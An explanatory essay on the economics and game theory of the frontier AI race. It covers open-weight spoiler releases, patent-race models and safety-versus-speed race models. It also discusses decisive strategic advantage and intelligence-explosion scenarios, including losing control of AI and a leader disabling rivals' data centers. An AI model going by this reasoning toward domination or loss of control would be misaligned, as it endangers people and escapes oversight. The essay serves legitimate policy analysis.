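# Does the race for frontier AI have one winner, and can a trailing competitor gain by giving its models away?

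## What is being raced for, and what counts as winning

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, released or not. A handful of companies build them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States are the best known, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI develop models of the same kind in China. Executives and officials usually describe the competition among these companies, and between the two countries, as a race. The US government said in its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 that it was "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

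A race can have a clear winner and still reward the runner-up, as a marathon does. In a winner-take-all race, the first finisher gets the whole prize and the second gets nothing, like the second-highest bidder in an auction for a single painting. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *AI race* uses a looser definition of winner-take-all, in which the first team to develop a technology gets "all (or most)" of the benefits. The "or most" matters because a second finisher can survive on the benefits the winner doesn't get.

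*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) expresses that difference as a number. It models two states competing to build an AI far more capable than any human, and gives the winner's advantage a value W between 0 and 1. The paper tries W = 1, where the winner takes everything, and W = 0.7, where the loser gets 0.3 for every 1 that the winner gets. At W = 0, finishing second is as good as finishing first. Anyone who calls AI a winner-take-all race is claiming that W is at or near 1. Whether that is plausible depends on the prize, and people who talk about the AI race have at least three in mind.

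### Profit, power and a decisive lead

The most ordinary prize is profit from selling AI. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has been telling investors about a total addressable market of $30 trillion. That figure is all the spending the company could in principle compete for, not a forecast of its sales or profit. Karpf put the company's actual record at two profitable quarters in a row. A seller wins by having a model that customers want and cannot get elsewhere. It can then earn a rent, which is profit above what it would earn if others could offer the same product. For example, if a developer could cover its costs and a normal return by charging $2 for a task, but charges $10 because no other model can do it, the extra $8 is rent.

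A second finisher can gain here too. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) observe that users care about price, speed, style and reliability as well as raw ability, so a model that is not the best can still attract them. They also find few network effects in AI. A product has network effects when it becomes more useful to each user as others join, as a telephone does, and these effects are the classic reason an early seller keeps its customers. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge strong arguments on both sides about whether AI companies will find some other lasting protection from competitors. Still, the runner-up in an ordinary product market normally makes some sales, and anyone who expects otherwise for AI has to explain what would lock customers in.

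Another prize is national advantage, meaning a state's military, political and economic weight relative to other states. The *AI Action Plan* says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits. A country could have the largest ecosystem without having been first at anything. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the United States and China, argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier models would be enormously advantageous to democracies, partly because it would give them early access to new means of cyberattack and influence over the rules under which others use AI.

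Companies can get rich from a technology without their governments gaining power over rivals. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that computers made little lasting difference to the balance of power, and that every developed country has them today. It contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which America's rivals also soon had, but the short period in which only one country had them was enough to decide a war. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also distinguishes corporate from national advantage, arguing that AI companies could slow down together without sacrificing either "commercial advantage" or the American lead. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in both.

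The second country can gain in absolute terms, because its factories and hospitals can use AI whoever built the best model. It may still lose in relative terms, since two rivals cannot both gain power over each other. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) uses this distinction to separate the United States and China from the rest. He regards AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for those two, meaning that only the front-runner wins anything, as in an election for a single seat. He argues that all other states can get AI good enough for their strategic needs without building a frontier model.

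The third prize is a decisive lead, an advantage large enough for its holder to stop all rivals from catching up. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" of 2014. His definition, quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), is more demanding and requires advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a state or company whose AI made it overwhelmingly strong could shut down every other AI program by force, and so make its position permanent. Arbel and Tokson write that doing this to a country like China would involve conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research at all, or threatening annihilation credibly enough to force permanent submission.

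The winner of the race might gain a large advantage that still isn't decisive. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, imagines the United States winning and ending up merely much stronger. It might be sure of eventual victory in a war, but only with sizable losses, or it might bargain from a better position and still have to compromise. He points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was the more powerful side by every measure but did not get the governments it wanted.

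With a decisive lead, W equals 1 by definition, and the loser may end up worse off than before the race started. The strongest version of "whoever wins AI wins" therefore depends on this third prize, even when the speaker's examples are about revenue or exports. Whether AI could give anyone such a lead is disputed, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats it as a key issue. Even a false belief in such a lead can do damage, because a competitor who fears being shut out for good has a reason to skimp on safety.

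### One winner, several winners or no finish line

The newsletter essay *The Bitter Lessons* notes that the space race had the Moon as its finish line, and nobody can name the equivalent for AI. Anthropic makes the same complaint about the word "race", though it wants the United States to extend its lead. It expects an ongoing contest on four fronts: the ability of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic change. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China. They think the American position is weaker in the other four than in the race for the most capable model.

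Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives the fullest classification of AI races. A simple race to a test score has a finish line and one winner, though he notes that the winner changes almost monthly. In an arms race, competitors rely on secrecy and on denying each other technology. An innovation race has many rounds and winners. A platform race, in which companies compete to have others build on their products, never ends.

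Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that a race requires a defined end state ("there is no GDP race"), but they identify the one that AI competition could have, a decisive lead. If they are right, the disputes over finish lines and decisive leads are largely the same, because without a decisive lead there is no finish line, and a country that falls behind can catch up later.

Whether the competition ever ends is a separate question from how the competitors divide the gains. Even in an endless contest, one company could hold first place for twenty years and take nearly all the revenue each year, though its lead would never be secure. A race with a definite end can also reward several competitors.

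A contest without an end is best described in relative terms. The leader is the developer or state that is ahead, and a trailing competitor is one behind it. The capability gap is the distance between two developers or their models, measured in test scores or months. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American systems were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. Leapfrogging means overtaking the leader. Arbel and Tokson give the example of the transformer, the design underlying today's language models. Google researchers described it in a public paper in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to take the lead from Google.

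### Closed models, open weights and free products

A trained language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted until the model produces useful text. Whether a developer releases those weights determines what its rivals can do with the model. If the developer keeps them on its own servers, the model is closed, as with GPT and Claude, and customers can send it questions but never have a copy. If the developer posts them publicly, the model is open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can run and adapt it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose weights the company promised in July 2026, is a current example. Krywko (2026) stresses in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that open-weight does not mean open-source. An open-source developer also discloses enough information and code for outsiders to study how it made the model, whereas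 weights alone can leave the data and development history unknown.

Rivals can learn from closed models too. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, for instance by collecting answers from a competitor's model to a million programming questions. The copy is usually imperfect, but it can reproduce some of the closed model's abilities without access to its weights.

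A company often gives away an expensive model because it sells a complement, a product that becomes more valuable when another becomes cheaper. Alibaba rents out computing power, which even a free model needs, and according to Graylin it released its Qwen models to drive customers to that cloud business. A developer can also keep charging for convenience. Moonshot can sell access to K3 on its own machines while other firms host the same weights, since many customers would rather pay than run 2.8 trillion parameters themselves.

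Neither motive requires ill will toward a competitor. In a spoiler release, however, the developer publishes research or a model to shrink the prize that a rival would otherwise win. In the earlier example, a firm that cannot win the $10 customers might publish a model good enough to do the same task, forcing the leader to cut its price toward $2. The two kinds of release can look identical from outside, and a single company may have both reasons at once.

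### A developer with one chance in five

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100 to whoever takes it alone. The leader has an 80% chance of winning, and the trailing developer has a 20% chance. In a winner-take-all race, the trailing developer's position is therefore worth 100 × 0.2 = 20 on average, although the developer would usually get nothing and occasionally get 100.

Now let the trailing developer publish its model. Say that this cuts the prize to 50, because people with a good free model will not pay much for a slightly better one, and that the two developers then split the 50 evenly. The trailing developer has 25 for certain. It should prefer that to an average of 20, even though half the prize has disappeared, and if it dislikes risk it would have settled for less. The leader's position falls from 80 to 25. (The missing 50 need not be waste. Much of it may have gone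 to customers as lower prices.)

These numbers are invented, and small changes can reverse the answer. If the trailing developer could get only a third of the remaining 50, it would have less than 17 and should keep its model closed. The assumptions behind the example are also doubtful. A weaker model may not hurt the leader's sales, and the leader might move faster by reading what the trailing developer publishes. The even split is the hardest assumption to justify, because a firm that gives its product away needs some other way to get paid. If the prize is a decisive lead, a trailing state might publish its model with no hope of a share, so that nobody gets the whole prize.

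The leader will also respond, perhaps by publishing a model of its own. Game theorists analyze such mutual adjustment using the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who have different favorite coffee shops but would each rather sit together. Once both are in the same shop, neither wants to leave alone for the other one. The example therefore has two equilibria, and in each, one friend misses out on their favorite shop. Publishing by the trailing developer is part of an equilibrium only if it is still that developer's better choice after the leader's best reply.

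### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A formal model lets a researcher work out exactly what follows from stated assumptions. Roussel and colleagues find that a mutual pause in development is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage, W, is smaller. However, they had to choose the values of W, and the model cannot determine what W is for real AI. They also state that their method identifies stable outcomes and does not predict what the other player will do.

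Experimenters can check that last part by having people or AI models play a race game with known rules and payoffs. This shows how players behave when they are told the prize and the odds. A government deciding about AI knows neither, and it has far more to lose than a participant in an experiment.

Records from other industries have real stakes and known outcomes, but it is hard to choose which industries to compare with AI. Arbel and Tokson expect AI knowledge to spread quickly, yet they acknowledge that the leaders in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines have stayed ahead for decades. Someone who started from those two cases would expect a long lead in AI too, so the analogy depends on whether AI is more like them or more like the industries where knowledge spread quickly. Arbel and Tokson argue that stealth and chip-making depend on factories and hands-on manufacturing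 skill, while AI advances spread through papers and access to the models.

Market and capability data have the great advantage of being about AI itself. An observer can see whether prices fell after a release and how many months separate the leading developers. It is much harder to know what prices would have done without the release, since many other things changed in the same month. Past gaps may also be a poor guide to future ones if the pace of development changes. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors.

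Companies and governments also state their own reasons. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, addressed to President Trump in January 2025: "America Must Win the AI War". Graylin observes that the loudest believers in a decisive lead are AI laboratories and their investors, who would benefit from lighter regulation and more public money. They could still be right, but because of that interest, their statements alone are weak evidence of what they believe and weaker evidence of what is true. Conduct is harder to fake, since a company that publishes its best model gives up something it could have sold, but the same act usually fits several motives.

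## Theory: models of a race with one prize

Economists worked out much of the theory of races in the early 1980s, using patents as their example. A patent gives the first inventor a temporary legal monopoly, so it is close to a prize that only one firm can win. In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* when such a race stays competitive and when only one firm stays in it.

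### When a small lead ends the race

In their simplest model, two firms compete to patent the same invention. A firm's chance of succeeding in a given month grows with its experience, and it gains experience only by paying for research. One firm starts slightly earlier. The patent is worth enough to justify the cost of research until the invention is made if one firm does it, but not if both do.

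Under these assumptions the follower never starts, however small the leader's head start. If both firms stayed in, both would lose money at first, but the leader, having more experience, would be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a rival. It would then never leave, and the follower, still expecting a loss, would have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend anything. Economists call this ε-preemption, after the symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. The follower stays out even though discovery is partly luck and its chance of winning may be almost as good as the leader's.

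In a second model, the follower may stay in the race for a while because it can become the leader. Research has two stages, and a lucky firm can finish the first before a more experienced rival does. In a third model, luck plays no part, and each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay. In each period, a firm can rest, take one step, or pay more than twice as much to take two. A follower quits if it is two or more steps behind, but if it is only one step behind, it sometimes takes two steps because the leader might be taking one to save money.

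Suppose the patent is worth 100, a single step costs 5 and a sprint costs 20. The leader has one step left and the follower has two. If the follower sprints while the leader walks, they tie, and each has a 50% chance of getting the patent. In equilibrium, the leader sprints 60% of the time and the follower quits 70% of the time. The follower's average gain is zero. A larger prize makes the leader sprint more often. It also lets evenly matched firms keep up an expensive contest for longer, duplicating much of their work.

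Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar result for two players competing for an "indivisible prize". The winner often behaves exactly as if the other player did not exist. Vickers (1985) adds in his thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*, that whether a player is far enough ahead for this to happen depends not only on distance but also on how much each player values the prize, how patient each is and how efficiently each does research. When Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, added luck to the model, the leader worked harder than the follower, and both worked harder as the gap closed.

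ε-preemption depends on the size of the market. Fudenberg and colleagues note that if two firms could both cover their costs, research would be worthwhile whatever the rival did, and no lead could scare anyone off. A good enough second place has the same effect. If the second firm to finish can still sell a version of the invention at a profit, it stays in the race.

### Does the challenger or the incumbent try harder?

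*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) describes a firm's incentive to innovate as the difference between what it earns if it invests and what it earns if it doesn't. That difference can be larger for a newcomer than for an incumbent. Suppose an incumbent earns 60 from its current product, and a better product would earn 100 for a firm selling it alone. The incumbent would gain only 40 by inventing the better product, because it would replace the old one, while a challenger with no product to replace would gain 100. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) traces this "replacement effect" to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1962.

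The incumbent should make a different comparison if the challenger is going to invent the product anyway. Suppose that if the challenger succeeds, the two firms share the market, and the incumbent earns 30 and the challenger 40. Since the incumbent would earn 100 as a monopolist, winning the patent is now worth 100 − 30 = 70 to it and only 40 to the challenger. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that an incumbent would therefore outbid any challenger and keep its monopoly.

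Their model treated competition for the patent as an auction that the higher bidder is certain to win. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, replied that when discovery is uncertain, the incumbent invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the time. The incumbent keeps earning its 60 until someone succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry. Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, finds that when anyone may enter the market, an incumbent that can commit to its research budget first has more reason to invest than any outsider. Vickers reviewed the early exchanges and concluded that no assumption about who moves first was entirely satisfactory. Theory alone doesn't settle whether a trailing AI company has more to gain from the next model than the leader has.

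The 1982 argument also depends on how much second place is worth. If the new product makes the old one worthless, an incumbent that loses the patent keeps nothing. The patent is then worth 100 to each firm, so the incumbent no longer has a reason to outbid its rival.

Vickers finds that when one patent race follows another, fierce competition in selling the products can make one firm more and more dominant, while milder competition can produce frequent changes of leader. He also describes a race in which one player only wants to stop its rival from getting the prize. That player gains a strategic advantage. This is the closest these models come to a spoiler release, but the player has to win the patent to block its rival, whereas a company that publishes its work gives the invention to everyone.

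### What a second prize does to effort

A little contest theory helps to test the AI models below, since it shows what a paying second place changes. Take two contestants. The winner gets A, the loser gets B, and a contestant's effort affects only P, its chance of winning. Its expected payoff is

P × A + (1 − P) × B − cost of effort = B + P × (A − B) − cost of effort.

A competitor gets at least B however hard it tries, so the incentive to try harder comes entirely from the gap A − B. Prizes of 130 and 30 produce the same effort as 100 and 0. Lazear and Rosen (1981) apply this reasoning to careers and suggest that large executive salaries may motivate everyone in a firm who has a chance of reaching the top.

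With three contestants, one can end up with neither prize, so they also have to compete for second place. Suppose that the two prizes add up to 100, that a contestant's chance of coming first equals its share of total spending, and that the remaining two compete for second place by the same rule.

| Division of the prize | Spending per contestant, two contestants | Spending per contestant, three contestants |
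|---|---|---|
| 100 for first, 0 for second | 25 | 22 |
| 70 for first, 30 for second | 10 | 17 |
| 50 for first, 50 for second | 0 | 14 |

An even split ends the contest between two. It only calms the contest among three, because nobody wants to be third.

The effect of B also depends on what the loser has to do to receive it. A country might benefit from a friendly rival's AI without building anything, which weakens its reason to race. A company has to build the second-best model before it can earn money from it. That income narrows the gap between the payoffs for first and second place, but it also gives a trailing developer a reason not to quit.

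### A race in which speed costs safety

In the patent models, research is expensive but harmless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines what happens when developers can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and the first AI is very powerful and possibly disastrous.

The race has n teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For example, a team with capability 0.4 and safety 0.3 scores 0.1. If it wins, the chance of disaster is 70%.

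A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his coauthors leave aside teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Enmity measures the gap between first and second place, much as W did in the model of Roussel and colleagues, but it covers attitudes as well as money.

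Consider the case where no team knows any team's capability, even its own. That sounds odd, but a laboratory can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Each race that it wins from a rival in this way improves its expected payoff by s × e. On the other side, it adds risk in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. The benefit and the cost balance when

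s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n).

The chance of disaster is 1 − s. More teams or more enmity raise it, and a larger μ lowers it, since skill then counts for more relative to corner-cutting. The values below give the chance of disaster at μ = 0.5, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for all three states of knowledge.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
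|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |

These percentages depend on an arbitrary μ, so they can't be used to estimate the risk from real AI. Comparing them with each other is more useful. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, a result that surprised the three authors. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind.

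Adding teams nearly always makes things worse. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. Weak teams are then the ones that cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

In the model, racing still erodes safety when losing teams also get something, but the effect can shrink to zero. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and no knowledge of capabilities, the risk falls from 75% at e = 1 to zero at e = 0.25, where the loser gets three-quarters of what the winner gets. The model gives this payoff to any team that loses, so it gives no team a reason to stay in the race. The model also assumes that only the winner's precautions affect the risk.

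### Luck, and knowing how close a rival is

The best score always wins in *Racing to the Precipice*. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that rule with a chance of winning that depends on the size of the lead. They call the strength of this dependence decisiveness, m. For two states whose scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

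exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)).

A state that is 0.5 ahead wins about 62% of the time when m = 1 and more than 99% of the time when m = 10. Low decisiveness fits the early stages of research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high decisiveness fits the last stages of a well-understood project.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may take more care because they are far apart, or less care because they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, above about m = 6 in their plotted example with strong enmity. They also find that the race is riskier when the eventual loser's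 tests can also cause a disaster.

Their historical cases show how this might work. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country sped up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. South Africa, by contrast, built its nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race with its rivals. The cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and each has other explanations. South Africa's neighbors, for instance, may have lacked the means to respond.

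Enmity enters this model as it did in the earlier one. The paper suggests that states wouldn't take great risks to be first with the next fighter jet, since the loser would be only slightly worse off. But when competitors are close, a modest second prize may not be enough to make the race safe. Suppose capabilities are public, the higher score wins for certain and the leader is 0.1 ahead. The leader's safety level is then 0.1 divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If second place is worth 10% of first place, safety is 0.11. If it is worth 70%, safety is still only 0.33, and it has to be worth 90% before the leader takes every precaution.

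### Safe and unsafe development over many rounds

The Anh Han and colleagues built a model of a longer race, which *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) restates and extends. Two developers must complete a fixed number of rounds. A SAFE developer pays for precautions and moves at normal speed, while an UNSAFE one skips them and moves faster. The first to finish takes the prize, or they split it if they tie. The slower developer keeps only its earnings from products sold along the way. An UNSAFE winner loses everything with probability p.

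Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but carries a probability p of losing the prize, and that earnings along the way are small enough to ignore. Two UNSAFE developers, who skip precautions, do better than two SAFE ones only if (1 − p) × 1.5 is greater than 1, which means p is below 33%. But when developers copy whichever strategy is earning more, UNSAFE spreads as long as p is below 78%, because an UNSAFE developer who meets a SAFE one takes the whole prize. If p is between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off with precautions, but competition leads developers to skip them.

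That range depends heavily on the prize being all-or-nothing. If the faster developer collected 70% of the prize and the slower one collected 30% when it finished, the same calculation would give a range of 33% to 56%. With an even split, the range would disappear. The game also assumes that a disaster hurts only the developers who took the risk, which fits a dangerous product that bankrupts its maker better than it fits the disaster Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

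The length of the race also affects how much the prize influences developers. Cimpeanu and colleagues set the prize at 10,000 and the income available in each round at 4. The prize is therefore worth 100 a round in a race of 100 rounds, far more than the income, but only 0.01 a round in a race of a million rounds, where developers care about their current products. When the risk is low in such a long race, developers may be too cautious, and the regulator's task is to encourage faster work. Cimpeanu and colleagues also find that unsafe development spreads less when a few developers have many more connections than the rest.

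### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Many people who think an AI race is unstoppable describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A promise to cooperate is therefore worthless without enforcement. Cooperation is easier to sustain in a stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each wants to hunt the stag if the other will, so cooperation is an equilibrium. Hunting rabbits separately is also an equilibrium, and a hunter who doubts that the other will go after the stag will hunt rabbits instead.

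Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, reach a more conditional conclusion than their title suggests. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that could replace human thinking on most tasks. Two countries each choose baseline or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that stays at baseline while the other accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of finishing first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if

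(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

Otherwise it is a coordination game with two equilibria, as in the stag hunt. Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.3 and c is 10. The left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so each country accelerates whatever the other does. If B rises to 60, the left side falls to 8, and mutual restraint becomes stable. A larger payoff for second place can change the game, though both accelerating remains an equilibrium.

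Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Restraint is then easier to sustain if steady development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. A country that breaks the agreement can expect years of retaliation. This threat becomes a weaker deterrent as AGI gets closer, and it doesn't deter at all if the countries can't detect each other's cheating.

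*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post of August 2026, considers a choice between building superhuman AI and not building it. Let W be the value of winning (not the 0-to-1 share in Roussel and colleagues' model), D the harm of a disaster and q the probability that the winner loses control and causes one. If a rival refrains, a developer who builds is sure to finish first. It gets W with probability 1 − q and suffers D with probability q. If it refrains as well, nothing changes, which counts as 0. Building pays only if

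(1 − q) × W − q × D > 0, which is the same as q < W / (W + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the value of winning halves and the disaster stays as bad, the threshold falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 9), or about 5%. If its rival holds back, a developer who puts the risk at 7% would build in the first case and hold back in the second. Shrinking the prize therefore makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, provided that whatever shrank it didn't also make AI safer or easier to build.

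The post uses this to answer the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that restraint makes no sense unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". The threshold depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with how good winning would be, which no experiment can measure. Ash is right only for someone who thinks a disaster is no worse than winning is good. Some people might think so. A reader of the post pointed out that winning could mean shaping the whole future by one's own values, or not dying of old age, and that W could then be as large as D.

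Being above the threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation either, since each side still has to trust the other. The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that two developers who both build have equal chances of winning. With D at nine times W and a risk of 15%, a developer should hold back only if it is at least 63% sure that its rival will do the same. Halving both W and the cost of losing, while keeping D the same, lowers the required confidence to about 31%.

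In the post's model, the payoff for second place doesn't affect the threshold, because a developer who builds against a restrained rival can't come second. It does affect how much trust is needed. At the same 15% risk, the required confidence falls from 63% to 46% if losing carries no penalty, and to 37% if the loser receives 30% of W. But with that 30% payoff, both developers prefer racing to a joint pause whenever the risk is below about 7%, so neither would want an agreement.

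*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) also calls AI a stag hunt, but for a different reason. One country's use of an AI model doesn't use the model up, so both countries can benefit, and they can gain more by cooperating on trade and on preventing dangerous mistakes. This argument works well for ordinary economic benefits, but it doesn't address the fear of a decisive lead, which two rivals can't share. The August post assumes a decisive lead, since the winner's AI defeats or prevents all others, and still finds a stag hunt when the risk is high enough. It is therefore the stronger reply to people who believe the race has one winner.

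### Falling behind on purpose

In the patent models, a follower quits to save money. In a dangerous race, a follower that can't win might also quit so that the leader can slow down and proceed more carefully.

In the limiting case in Emery-Xu and colleagues, where the higher score always wins and capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. If enmity is 0.5, a safe victory by the leader is worth 0.5 to the trailing state. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the trailing state can expect 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. With a lead of 0.3, safety is 0.6 and the trailing state can expect 0.3. The trailing state's expected payoff triples because it is further behind, so it would want to give up some of its capability if it could do so publicly.

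This reasoning fails in a true winner-take-all race. At an enmity of 1, the trailing state gets nothing whether or not the leader is careful, so it has no reason to make the leader's victory safer. Pausing makes sense for a trailing competitor only if it would benefit from the leader's victory without continuing to compete. A company that could earn runner-up income from its own model would lose that income by pausing.

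*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deploying risky technology, reaches a similar conclusion. In the model, if the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state isn't very capable, that state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. Argentina and Brazil are a partial parallel, since both had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but did not. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the visible gap with the nuclear powers made a race pointless.

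The leader can respond to a trailing developer's pause only if it notices the pause. It must also believe that the trailing developer can't secretly resume and overtake it. The delay in Fudenberg and colleagues' third model matters here, because a follower whose progress is hidden for a few months can close a small gap before the leader reacts. A leader who suspects this will keep racing.

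## Theory: whether a lead in AI would become permanent

The first developer of an AI system does not get exclusive rights to the technology, as it might with a patented invention, so a rival six months behind would ordinarily get there six months later. Anyone who thinks the race has one winner has to explain what would stop the rival. The usual explanation is that AI can do AI research, so the leader's better AI would keep widening its lead.

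### How a lead of months could become decisive

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could also design better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* added competing projects to the theory. He compared how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it with how far one project is ahead of the next. If the change takes days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts, and it may gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the change takes decades, several projects can go through it at the same time, and perhaps none will get far enough ahead to dominate the others.

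Recent versions of the argument describe in more detail how a lead could become permanent. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, once AI does all the research, the pace of progress depends only on how good the AI is. The leader has the best AI, so it improves fastest, and any gap "could only grow over time". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and then many AIs work together to design the next generation. The developer could gain a "strategic monopoly" that lasts for years or indefinitely. The paper warns that this process is very dangerous, and that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of the AI to avoid falling behind.

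The research organization Forethought has published two of the most detailed versions of the argument that a lead could become permanent. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI systems that do AI research could set off rapidly accelerating progress by improving software, even if ideas keep getting harder to find. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) extends the reasoning to whole economies. If AI and robots can do all work, a country can invest its output in more AI and robots, which produce more output. The leading country might then produce over 99% of the world's goods without attacking anyone.

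### A leader and a follower under one growth law

A simple equation shows when a small lead grows. Let A be the capability of a developer's AI, measured by how much research it can do, and suppose that

dA/dt = A^p.

The left side is the speed at which the AI improves. If p = 1, an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, which produces ordinary exponential growth. If p is below 1, it improves less than twice as fast, and if p is above 1, more than twice as fast. (This p is an exponent, unrelated to the probability p in the SAFE and UNSAFE race.)

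Now give the leader a starting level of 1.2 and the follower 1.0, and let both obey the same law. When p = 2, the solution is

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − A₀ × t),

where A₀ is the starting level. The leader's capability runs to infinity when 1.2 × t reaches 1, at t = 0.833. The follower has by then reached only 1 / (1 − 0.833) = 6. To put this on a calendar, let one unit of time be three years, so that the follower starts six months behind and the leader's capability becomes infinite after 30 months. The table gives the leader's capability divided by the follower's.

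| Time since the start | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 12 months | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| 24 months | 1.15 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| 29 months | 1.14 | 1.20 | 7.00 |

With p below 1 the ratio shrinks toward one, at p = 1 it never changes, and above 1 it grows without limit.

But at p = 2, the follower is still exactly six months behind after 29 months. It reaches every level of capability six months after the leader did, and its own capability becomes infinite at month 36. The gap in capability has grown only because capability now rises much more in a month. So the growth law alone doesn't make a lead permanent, even when p is well above 1. The leader has to use its six months of enormous superiority to stop the follower, such as by disabling its data centers or buying up the chips it needs. Bostrom's comparison matters because six months is a short delay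 if the whole change takes decades, but plenty of time to act if it takes weeks.

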